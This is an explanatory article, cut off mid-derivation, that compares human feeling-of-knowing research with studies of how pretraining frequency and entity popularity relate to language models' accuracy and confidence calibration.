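# Pretraining frequency and familiarity as a cue for language model confidence

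## Familiarity, confidence and knowing what one knows

In pretraining, developers fit a large language model to an enormous body of text by making it predict the next word, billions of times. Most of what the finished model can recite about the world comes from this stage. The text covers some subjects much more than others. For example, many pages mention Marie Curie, but far fewer mention Ellen Gleditsch, a Norwegian radiochemist who worked in Curie's Paris laboratory. Almost any model will answer with high confidence that Curie was born in Warsaw. If a user asks where Gleditsch was born (Mandal, Norway), a wrong answer is more likely and the model's confidence will usually be lower. In general, accuracy rises with the number of times a subject appears in the training text.

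It is less clear what this confidence depends on. On the familiarity account, it depends on how familiar a question looks. Gleditsch's name is rare, so a question about her gets low confidence regardless of what the model has retained about her. On the competence account, confidence depends on information about whether the model can answer the question, and it is lower for Gleditsch because the model is less likely to have retained the fact. Both accounts fit the two birthplace questions. Their predictions differ only on more unusual questions, which matter to anyone who relies on a model's confidence as a warning. If confidence depends on familiarity, the warning fails when a question looks routine but the model's answer is wrong.

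### The terms

Pretraining frequency, or exposure, is how often an entity, fact or type of problem occurs in a model's pretraining text. Developers seldom publish that text, so researchers often use popularity as a proxy, measured for example by Wikipedia page views or the number of language editions with a page on the entity. The long tail is the large number of entities and facts that each appear rarely. Familiarity is how strongly a particular input matches what a particular model has seen, whether or not the model can answer it. A question can be familiar even if nobody has written it before, because its names and phrasing are common.

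Confidence also comes in two kinds. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token-probability confidence is the probability the model gives to the words of its own answer, such as the letter B rather than A, C or D on a multiple-choice question. Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked, such as "I'm 70% sure". In their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) conclude that token-probability confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The two can differ for the same answer, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

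Researchers compare confidence with accuracy in several ways. Calibration is how closely the two match. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that is positive. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). An example with ten invented questions shows how much these measures can differ.

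| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 66% |
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Mean confidence is 85% and accuracy is 50%, so the model is overconfident by 35 points. It still ranks its answers well. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of them, for an AUROC of 0.92. The two exceptions arise because the wrong answer to question 4 has higher confidence than the right answers to questions 5 and 6. Subtracting 35 points from every confidence removes the average overconfidence without changing the ranking or the AUROC. Calibration is still poor, because five of the six answers now between 53% and 63% are right, while the four below them are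 all wrong.

Real models can show the same combination in a milder form. In Steyvers and Peters's example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old when they wrote their review, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident.

### Where the two accounts part

A question can look familiar or unfamiliar, and the model can be able or unable to answer it. Crossing the two gives four cases.

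| | Model able to answer | Model unable to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | Both accounts predict high confidence | Familiarity account: high. Competence account: low |
| **Unfamiliar question** | Familiarity account: low. Competence account: high | Both accounts predict low confidence |

A question about Curie's birthplace belongs at the top left, and one about Gleditsch's belongs at the bottom right if the model has not retained the answer. The top right is for questions that pair a famous name with a fact few texts mention, such as the maiden name of Curie's maternal grandmother. The bottom left is for questions that use an obscure name but require no knowledge of the person, such as "Ellen Gleditsch was born in December 1879, so how old was she on New Year's Day 1900?" A model that can subtract should answer 20.

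Familiarity is usually a good cue, because text that mentions a subject often also tends to state the facts about it often. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 50 questions on familiar subjects and 10 of 50 on unfamiliar ones, and its confidence depends only on familiarity, at 80% for every familiar question and 20% for every unfamiliar one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it gets 80% of the first group and 20% of the second right. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.80, slightly above the GPT-3.5 figure. A model can therefore get a respectable score on an ordinary set of questions from a signal that contains no information about the individual answer.

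The failures all occur in the two cells where the accounts disagree. The model answers ten familiar questions wrongly with 80% confidence and ten unfamiliar questions correctly with 20% confidence. On those twenty questions alone, every wrong answer would have higher confidence than every right one, giving an AUROC of zero. How well confidence appears to separate right from wrong answers therefore depends on the mix of questions, which is why most of the informative experiments deliberately construct questions for these two cells.

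### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists studied the same problem in people decades earlier. People who cannot recall a name often feel sure they know it, which is called the feeling of knowing. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, devised the standard way to study it. People try to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, and if they fail, they judge whether they would recognise it. They then take a recognition test. In an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the question is about the largest planet and the test offers Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, and found that the feeling was a relatively accurate guide to what people would later recognise.

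Hart proposed that the mind has a monitor with direct access to what memory holds. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to a computer disk's directory, where one can check that a file exists without opening it. This is the strongest form of the competence account, and it readily explains why the feeling of knowing is usually right.

Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued instead that the feeling of knowing arises from the question. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, which almost nobody has memorised. Some problems were repeated many times, so people gradually learned the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and computing it, a deadline meant to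 be too short for them to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to compute, and a correct retrieval earned a much larger reward.

People mostly chose well. But Reder and Ritter had separately varied how often people saw a whole problem and how often they saw its parts, and exposure to the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did. Their most informative trials switched the operator. *Metamemory*, Koriat's later review of the field, gives the example of 38 + 54 becoming 38 × 54. People were as likely to think they could retrieve the answer to the switched problem as to the original, although they had never learned the answer to the switched one. In these trials, which belong in the top right of the table, people's feeling of knowing tracked how the problem looked.

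A feeling of knowing could still come from retrieving a wrong answer, a possibility that matters for language models too. Someone who has practised 38 + 54 might misread 38 × 54 as that sum, briefly recall 92, and feel sure because of it. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) tested this possibility. Twenty-five students worked for over an hour on multiplications and an invented operation, choosing whether to retrieve or compute each answer. A quarter of the trials used problems that students had to answer on only two of every seven appearances. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as they had made their choice, so the problems grew familiar while their link to any answer stayed weak. Students should seldom choose retrieval on these problems if the choice depends on glimpsing an answer, but should choose it more often as exposures increase if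 it depends on familiarity. Schunn and colleagues conclude in favour of familiarity, and report that it still governed the choice when the exposure had taken place 24 hours earlier.

The effect also appears outside arithmetic. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested people on word pairs in which the first word, the cue, was meant to prompt recall of the second, the target. Beforehand, people rated half of the cues for pleasantness, which made those words familiar without teaching anything about their partners. These ratings raised the feeling of knowing but did not change recall. Having people generate the targets instead of reading them improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. The results were less clear-cut in another experiment with general-knowledge questions, where prior exposure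 to the target also raised the feeling of knowing.

Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim followed in 1993 with a study in which people learned lists of word pairs one after another. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot's *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (2001), people who failed to recall a target felt surer they would recognise it when the second list reused cue words from the first, but reusing the targets had no such effect. Koriat and Levy-Sadot also point to a weakness in this evidence, which is that familiar cues led people to produce more answers, both correct and incorrect, in one of the 1993 experiments. The cues may therefore have raised their confidence by bringing more to mind.

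### Koriat's rival view

In his accessibility account, Asher Koriat agrees with Reder that people cannot directly inspect what their memory holds. But he thinks they judge whether they know something by trying to retrieve it, and that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind during the attempt and how easily. People cannot check whether the fragments they retrieve are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling as well as right ones.

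In one of his experiments people memorised a string of four letters, such as KBDR, and after a delay reported whatever letters they could. The feeling of knowing rose with the number of correct letters (a correlation of 0.83 across the grouped data) and almost as strongly with the number of wrong ones (0.76). Actual recognition rose with correct letters (0.61) and fell with wrong ones (−0.52). The feeling still predicted recognition fairly well because about 90% of the letters that people recalled were correct. On this account the feeling is accurate because memory is mostly accurate. Familiarity works in a similar way in the 100 invented questions, because familiar questions are mostly answerable.

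It should then fail on questions that bring mostly wrong material to mind. To find such questions, Koriat (1995) sorted general-knowledge questions by the answers that one group of people gave. Most questions drew more right answers than wrong ones, but some, which he called consensually wrong, drew more wrong answers. A second group gave quick feeling-of-knowing ratings and took a test with two options. The ratings were nearly identical for the two kinds of question, 76.1 and 76.4. Recognition was 73.3% for the ordinary questions and 43.9% for the consensually wrong ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the consensually wrong questions, people were less likely to be right the surer they felt, with an average within-person correlation of −0.18, compared with +0.31 on the ordinary questions.

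Koriat and Levy-Sadot later combined the two theories in sequence. Familiarity first determines whether a person searches memory, and the feeling of knowing then depends on how much the search retrieves. Their example is a question about which American state contains Yale University. None of the Israelis they asked knew, but 42% gave a wrong answer, and the wrong answers covered nine states. The name Yale is familiar enough to start a search, and there are many states to retrieve. When Koriat and Levy-Sadot varied the two factors independently, both raised the feeling of knowing, but the amount of accessible material mattered mostly when the question was familiar. This interaction appeared in delayed judgments but not in immediate ones, as expected if familiarity acts before the amount retrieved does.

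Most of this work concerns questions that look familiar but that people cannot answer. Questions that look unfamiliar but are answerable get less attention, though the combined theory does suggest that people could respond to them with a fast "don't know", without searching for an answer they might have found.

### When familiarity changes what people do

People act on these feelings. Koriat's review describes work in which students won one shekel for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and could skip questions. Whether they gave an answer depended almost entirely on their confidence in it, with a correlation of 0.93 on recognition questions and 0.97 on recall. They relied on their confidence just as much on deceptive questions, where it was nearly useless for judging whether they were right.

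So having seen a cue before should change how often people answer "don't know". *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013) tested this in seven experiments. In the first three, 96 Polish students rated 180 words for pleasantness, 30 of which later served as cues. The students then studied 66 word pairs for 2.5 seconds each, tried to recall the partner of each cue, and either chose a partner from three options or answered "don't know".

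Familiar cues raised the feeling of knowing from 43.0 to 50.8 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, the only one of the three in which people rated it. Across all three, familiar cues reduced "don't know" answers in the recognition test from 34% to 29%. They did not measurably improve recognition memory. When people in the third experiment had to choose an option on every question, accuracy was 69% with familiar cues and 68% with the others. The answers that people volunteered were also about equally accurate, at 83% and 84%. Recall rose slightly with familiar cues, from 16% to 18%, but the design cannot show whether people remembered more or just held back less.

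Hanczakowski and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how well people told their own right answers from their wrong ones, separately from how readily they volunteered an answer. Familiar cues did not reliably change discrimination (1.02 against 1.10), but they clearly changed how readily people answered. The illusion raised confidence in right and wrong answers together, like a constant added to all ten confidences in the worked example, so measuring discrimination alone would not have revealed it.

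In the fourth experiment, 32 students in Cardiff rated their confidence in each forced choice. Mean confidence was 60.3% with familiar cues and 55.4% without. Accuracy was 58% and 55%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about two points with familiar cues and by less than half a point without them. Seeing a word once beforehand reliably raised confidence and produced slight overconfidence. In the fifth experiment, the drop in "don't know" answers appeared even when no recall attempt came before the test, so familiarity can act without a prior search. In the seventh, the drop was five points when the test reinstated the cue and one point when it did not.

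The two theories now more or less coexist. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2017), in *Metamemory in a familiar place*, treat it as established that the feeling of knowing depends on both partial information about the answer and the familiarity of the cue.

### From people to language models

None of this shows how a language model's confidence works, though it suggests good hypotheses. Steyvers and Peters report that people and models both tend to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence can predict accuracy about equally well. But similar behaviour can have different causes. On the usual theory, people judge their confidence by separately evaluating their own first response, and Steyvers and Peters doubt that a language model does this unless a prompt asks for it. They also suggest that later training, which rewards the kind of answers people prefer, may teach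 models to avoid expressing uncertainty. That would raise stated confidence for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

In the human experiments, people become familiar with a word within minutes by rating its pleasantness, which teaches them nothing about the answer. A language model becomes familiar with a subject during pretraining, through many documents that usually contain the answers as well as the name. A researcher who wants to repeat the human experiments on a model therefore has to deliberately separate familiarity from knowledge.

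The human and model measures also correspond only roughly. A feeling of knowing concerns an answer the person has not produced, so the closest equivalent is a model's prediction, before it attempts a task, that it will succeed. Token-probability confidence concerns an answer already given, so it is closer to the judgments the Cardiff students made after a forced choice.

The objection that Schunn and colleagues had to answer does carry over. Suppose a researcher alters a famous puzzle so that it needs a different solution, and a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The look of the puzzle may have raised the model's confidence directly, as Reder's theory proposes. Or the puzzle may have called up the old solution, and the confidence is in that solution, which the model has seen many times and assigns a high probability. High confidence in the top right cell is evidence that the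 model cannot tell when it is wrong, but it does not by itself show which of these two things happened.

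## Accuracy and confidence measured against counts in training data

The simplest way to study familiarity in a language model is to count how often a subject appears in the training text and compare the counts with the model's answers. Researchers first did this for accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched public training corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. A model retrained without some of the documents did worse on the related questions, so exposure causes at least part of the difference. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a question set called PopQA and used Wikipedia page views, instead of counts, to measure the popularity of each entity.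 Accuracy rose with popularity, and larger models improved mainly on the popular entities.

Confidence should also rise with exposure, because training on a statement raises the probability the model assigns to it. On the competence account, confidence should rise with exposure to the fact the question asks for, whereas on the familiarity account, exposure to the subject is enough.

### Counting exposure

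Researchers count how often something appears in training data by searching for its name, but names are ambiguous. Wikidata, a free database that many of these studies use, lists "us" as an alias of the United States, and a search for it would also find every ordinary use of the word. A fact involves two names, so researchers usually count the documents that mention both, assuming that a document naming Marie Curie and Warsaw probably says that she was born there. But developers split documents into fixed-length sequences before training, so two names at opposite ends of a long document may never appear in the same sequence.

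Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by reconstructing the training batches of OLMo, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted a pair only when both names appeared in the same sequence. Counting pairs within whole documents instead gave totals only about 6% higher. Outside researchers can't make either count for closed models, so they use popularity as a substitute.

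### What exposure changes inside a model

Merullo and colleagues wanted to know what exposure does to a model's internal workings. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", it has to get from its representation of Davis to its representation of "trumpet" through many nonlinear steps. For some relations, though, one linear formula gives almost the same result for every musician:

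o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the representation of the subject at a middle layer, o is the final representation from which the model produces its answer, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that are fixed for each relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the representation of Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and measured the share of these edits that worked.

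They repeated this for two dozen factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, at eight points in the training of two OLMo models. The share of successful edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, against 0.66 for the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. More than 90% of edits worked when the average number of joint occurrences exceeded about 1,000 for the larger OLMo model (7 billion parameters), 2,000 for GPT-J, an older open model of similar size, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model (1 billion). This held for the OLMo models whether they reached the count early or late in training.

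These counts are averages over a relation, so they do not mean that a model needs a thousand mentions to learn one fact. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, but the larger OLMo model, given five worked examples, named the right constellation 84% of the time. Only 44% of the edits worked for this relation.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to estimate from a model's behaviour how often a term had appeared in its training text. One version used the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer, on the intuition that models are more confident about frequent terms. It did little better than guessing the average frequency. A version that also used the measures of linear structure estimated an answer's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but it did barely better than guessing when estimating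 how often the subject and answer occurred together.

The model therefore contained information about frequency that the probability of its answer hardly reflected. This is weak evidence against the simplest form of the familiarity account, in which token-probability confidence more or less reflects training counts. The regression was tested on relations that were not in its training data, and the probabilities a model gives to capital cities may not be comparable to those it gives to people's mothers.

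### Popularity as models judge it

A model can also report on popularity when asked. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the third generation of OLMo. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products), had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, and counted how often the names appeared. They kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of each type, 2,000 in all. Two OLMo models then rated each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, picked the more popular entity in every pair within a type. The table gives the average rank correlation of each measure with the training counts. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, regardless of the size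 of the increase.

| Measure | All 400 per type | 200 rarest | 200 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Ratings, 7-billion model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Ratings, 32-billion model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise choices, 7-billion model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise choices, 32-billion model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The numbers in the first column depend heavily on the choice of entities. A ranking that placed all 200 frequent entities above all 200 rare ones, and ordered each half at random, would score 0.75. The models can clearly tell famous names from obscure ones. Within each half, their judgments follow the counts much less closely, though the pairwise choices still do better than page views. Page views are almost useless for telling which of two rare entities appeared more often, so studies should be cautious about using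 them to measure the long tail.

A model has information about how often it has seen a name and can use it when someone asks. The familiarity account also requires the model to rely on this information when judging an answer, which Mozafari and colleagues did not test.

### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, compared popularity with accuracy and confidence. They asked Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, from Meta), Qwen2 (7 billion, from Alibaba) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

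The study measured popularity in three ways. Question popularity is the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the film, song or player, and answer popularity is the same number for the director, performer or city. Co-occurrence is the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. The study removed names found in more than 6,000 documents from the film and song questions, because a name like "Queen" usually doesn't refer to the band. It also removed any question on which a model gave an empty answer or one that matched nothing in Wikidata. This left 8,184 questions about films, 13,136 about players and 852 of the original 2,157 about songs.

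The table shows their results for question popularity. The last column gives the correlation with accuracy divided by its maximum possible value, for a reason explained below.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with confidence | Accuracy correlation ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Llama 3 | 72.65% | 90.68% | 0.317 | 0.404 | 0.411 |
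| Films | Qwen2 | 42.85% | 82.32% | 0.433 | 0.413 | 0.505 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 94.78% | 98.80% | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.348 |
| Songs | Llama 3 | 38.97% | 79.74% | 0.277 | 0.369 | 0.328 |
| Songs | Qwen2 | 25.82% | 78.00% | 0.362 | 0.300 | 0.478 |
| Songs | GPT-3.5 | 73.36% | 94.84% | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
| Players | Llama 3 | 13.37% | 60.09% | 0.118 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Players | Qwen2 | 9.90% | 74.76% | 0.014 | 0.151 | 0.027 |
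| Players | GPT-3.5 | 34.89% | 79.06% | 0.288 | 0.351 | 0.349 |

In seven of the nine rows, question popularity correlates more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that models may become more confident just because a question is familiar, even when they cannot answer it correctly. If so, the result directly supports the familiarity account.

### A ceiling on one of the correlations

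Popularity's correlations with confidence and with accuracy are not quite comparable, because confidence can take any value between 0% and 100% while an answer is only right or wrong. GPT-3.5 answered 94.78% of the film questions correctly. Even if all its mistakes were about the least popular films, the correlation between popularity and accuracy would be far from 1, because all the films it got right have the same outcome regardless of popularity.

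The correlation between a question's popularity rank and whether the model answers it correctly can be at most √(3p(1−p)), where p is the share of questions the model gets right. Popularity ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, and answers scored 1 or 0 have a variance of p(1−p). The correlation is highest when the right answers fill the top of the ranking. Their average position is then 1−p/2, and the average position of the wrong answers is (1−p)/2, so the gap is one half for any p. The covariance is p(1−p) times that gap, or p(1−p)/2, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the maximum.

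The maximum possible correlation for accuracy is about 0.39 when accuracy is 94.78%, and only 0.87 even when accuracy is 50%. Correlations for confidence have no such limit. After the accuracy correlations are divided by their maximum, as in the last column of the table, confidence has the higher correlation in only four of the nine rows, and in one of those the difference is 0.002. Most of confidence's apparent advantage over accuracy could therefore come from the way accuracy is scored.

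The result of the same division equals twice the AUROC minus one, where the AUROC measures how well question popularity alone ranks the model's right answers above its wrong ones. The values in the last column correspond to AUROCs between 0.51 (Qwen2 on players) and 0.75 (Qwen2 on films). Popularity is a useful cue in most rows but nearly useless in one. The correction is approximate because many rare entities share the same popularity score, and these ties change the maximum somewhat.

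A better test would check whether confidence still rises with popularity among wrong answers alone. The basketball questions come close to this test because 90% of Qwen2's answers and 87% of Llama 3's are wrong, so any correlation over all the answers mostly reflects the wrong ones. Confidence still rises with the player's popularity (correlations of 0.151 and 0.173), so it matches correctness slightly less well for better-known players (correlations of −0.126 and −0.052). These effects are small, but they are in the direction the familiarity account predicts, on the questions where competence can contribute least to confidence.

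### Why overconfidence still shrinks

The general trend in the same data seems to point the other way. Ni and colleagues found that models were overconfident at every level of popularity, but less so on popular subjects, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. It may seem odd that confidence correlates more strongly with popularity but rises less. A rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so there is no conflict. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions about obscure, middling and famous films, with these invented results:

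| Films | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Middling | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Famous | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

If every answer within a group has the same confidence, the rank correlation between popularity and confidence is 1. The correlation between popularity and accuracy is only 0.41, because some answers about famous films are wrong and some about obscure films are right. Yet accuracy rises by 50 points with popularity, while confidence rises by 10.

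The real figures show a similar compression. Question popularity falls from films to songs to basketball players, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy widens in the same order for all three models, from 18 to 41 to 47 points for Llama 3, from 39 to 52 to 65 for Qwen2, and from 4 to 21 to 44 for GPT-3.5. The sets also differ in other ways, since a birthplace is a different kind of fact from a director, and models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions in general. In a related result, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compared 16 small models in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* and found that the more accurate ones were better calibrated. They suspect that this came mainly from the higher accuracy and not from better-judged confidence.

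Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found more overconfidence on rare subjects with two other measures of confidence, the consistency of a model's repeated answers and the probability it gave when asked. They asked open models nearly 30,000 questions about birth dates, company founders and composers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, looked well calibrated on birth dates when they pooled everyone. When they split people by the number of Wikipedia pages linking to them, it was better calibrated on the well-linked people than on the obscure ones. Across their tests, answers about popular entities tended to be right more often than other answers with the same confidence, and answers about rare entities less often.

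At the same confidence, answers about popular subjects are right more often than answers about less popular ones, so on average confidence underreacts to popularity. If models generally overreacted to familiarity, the pattern would be reversed. But the average is little evidence about the few questions that pair a famous name with an obscure fact, where the familiarity account predicts failure.

Pooling also limits what recalibration can do. A standard correction adjusts confidence scores to match how often answers at each level are right. For Mistral-7B on composers, this removed most of the average calibration error but slightly increased the differences hidden within groups. Chen and colleagues did better by sorting questions into groups and fitting a separate correction for each. They used a decision tree to form the groups from the model's internal representation of the question, without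 using the popularity figures.

### Popularity as a correction

If confidence changes too little with popularity, adding popularity should help predict which answers are right. Ni and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on half of each dataset and evaluating it on the other half. Their baseline was confidence alone, with a cut-off chosen on the training half. The averages below cover all three models and all three datasets.

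| What the prediction used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 78.44% |
| Confidence and question popularity | 79.16% |
| Confidence and popularity of the model's answer | 79.69% |
| Confidence and co-occurrence of question and answer | 82.97% |
| Confidence and all three | 83.68% |

The full set of counts adds 5.24 percentage points, and co-occurrence accounts for most of the gain. Question popularity adds only 0.72 points, which suggests confidence already contains most of the useful information in popularity. The largest improvements came from the two small models on films, where Llama 3 went from 83% to 93% and Qwen2 from 80% to 92%. GPT-3.5 gained less than a point on either films or players.

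Llama 3 named Coline Serreau as the director of *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté* with 95% confidence, but the director was Claude Lelouch. The network rejected the answer because only one Wikipedia document mentions both the film and Serreau. The correction can also fail when the count misses a true link. Llama 3 correctly named Rob Epstein as the director of *The Celluloid Closet* with 99% confidence, but the network rejected the answer because the search found no document that mentioned both him and the film.

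Counting how often Wikipedia mentions a question's subject and the model's answer together measures familiarity, but it also partly checks whether the answer is correct. For example, Wikipedia will rarely mention a film together with someone wrongly named as its director. To see how well models could do without such counts, Ni and colleagues also had them rate their own familiarity with the question's subject, with their answer, and with the link between the two, from 1 to 10. These ratings raised correct predictions to 80.29%, a gain of under two percentage points.

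The film answers also show some signs of the failure that the familiarity account predicts, in which a model is confidently wrong about better-known subjects. Ni and colleagues examined the Llama 3 answers that were misjudged from confidence alone but judged correctly with the counts. Among the film questions, the confidently wrong answers (average confidence 91%) were about films with pages in 47 languages on average, while the hesitant right answers (78%) were about films with pages in 24. The order was reversed for songs and basketball players, so the pattern is not general.

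Confidence also seems to track different counts depending on what the model knows. For all three models, on films and on songs, confidence correlated more strongly with the co-occurrence of the question's subject and the model's own answer (0.30 to 0.68) than with question popularity (0.21 to 0.41). That fits the competence account better, because co-occurrence reflects the specific link between the two names. On basketball players, confidence correlated more strongly with question popularity in all three models. One reading is that confidence reflects the link where the model has learned one, and the popularity of the name where it has not.

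The models' wrong answers tended to be more famous than the right answers but less often mentioned together with the question's subject. Ni and colleagues suggest that on the basketball questions, the smaller models often guess a well-known city, which is right when the player happens to come from one. On these questions, the popularity of the correct city correlated with accuracy at 0.29 for Llama 3 and 0.35 for Qwen2, but with confidence at only 0.06 and 0.08.

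### Parents and children

A year earlier, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models judge their own knowledge better on less common questions. One set of 1,513 questions asks for a celebrity's mother or father, and the other asks for a child of that parent. The first kind of question should be more common in training text, though nobody counted them. Two versions of GPT-3.5 answered each question and labeled each answer "certain" or "uncertain".

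| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Share called "certain" | Share of "certain" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Name the parent | 55% | 64% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Name a child | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Name the parent | 58% | 77% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Name a child | 13% | 44% | 71% |

Stated confidence fell on the rarer questions, but much less than accuracy did. Token-probability confidence seemed to do better. Ni and colleagues used a cut-off to turn it into a yes-or-no judgment, and on the child questions this judgment matched the outcome for 85.9% of the Instruct model's answers and 88.2% of the Turbo model's. But the models got 84.6% and 86.8% of these questions wrong, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched the outcome almost as often.

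The choice of cut-off largely explains the conflict with the later study. In 2024 the team picked a new cut-off for each dataset, so a model could give high probabilities to hard questions without penalty. In 2025 they used the raw probabilities, which counted these as errors. A measure of discrimination avoids the problem. The 2024 correlations between token probability and correctness, converted with the formula above, give AUROCs of about 0.76 for parents and 0.83 for children with the Instruct model, and 0.84 and 0.86 with the Turbo model. So token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well on the rarer questions (children). Rarity seems to have distorted the level of confidence more than how well it ranked answers.

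The parent-and-child questions also show a weakness in counting how often pairs occur together. Both sets of questions draw on the same collection of celebrities and parents, and each pair appears together in the same documents whichever person the question names. Co-occurrence therefore cannot explain why accuracy fell from over 50% to around 15% when the questions were reversed. A model learns a fact in a particular direction, which a count of documents does not capture.

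### Fame, ease and clean data

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, a model that could see the correct answer gave a hint. The researchers tested whether models resist correction more on familiar subjects, using Llama 3.3 on a tenth of PopQA. They found no consistent relation between accuracy and the page views of either the question's subject or its answer. This is weak evidence against an effect on confidence, because the experiment measured accuracy after hints, which may have helped most on questions the model could not answer alone. It also measured popularity with page views, which work poorly for rare entities.

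The larger difficulty is that popular entities differ from rare ones in more than exposure. Users ask more questions about famous people, so post-training may cover them better. Some answers about them are also easier to guess, since a model that always names a big city will sometimes be right. Reference databases are probably more reliable for famous people, so some answers marked wrong for obscure people may be right. Chen and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was satisfactorily calibrated on the birth dates of American and French people but very poorly calibrated on those of almost all Indian and Chinese people. That could reflect exposure, the amount of English text about each country, differences in how names are spelled in the Latin alphabet, or errors in the data. A correlation between popularity and confidence can't separate these factors, which would take an experiment that changes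 exposure and holds the rest fixed.

Most of the tested models are also old. GPT-J dates from 2021, the tested version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 from 2024. Mozafari and colleagues used the only recent models, from the OLMo family, but did not measure the models' confidence in their answers. Newer and larger models can answer more questions of this kind, so the point at which a subject becomes rare for them has probably shifted, and the size of these gaps may have changed with it.

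## Why training ties confidence to frequency

Researchers can tell from counts in natural text that confidence rises with exposure, but not why it does. Part of the explanation follows mathematically from the pretraining objective. The rest has to come from experiments in which researchers control how often each fact appears in the training data.

### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token it gave 99% adds 0.01 to the loss, one it gave 50% adds 0.69, and one it gave 1% adds 4.61. Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the loss than hesitant ones.

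Suppose a model's preferred completion is right in 70% of sentences of some kind, and the model gives that completion the same probability q each time. If all other completions count as a single alternative, the average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

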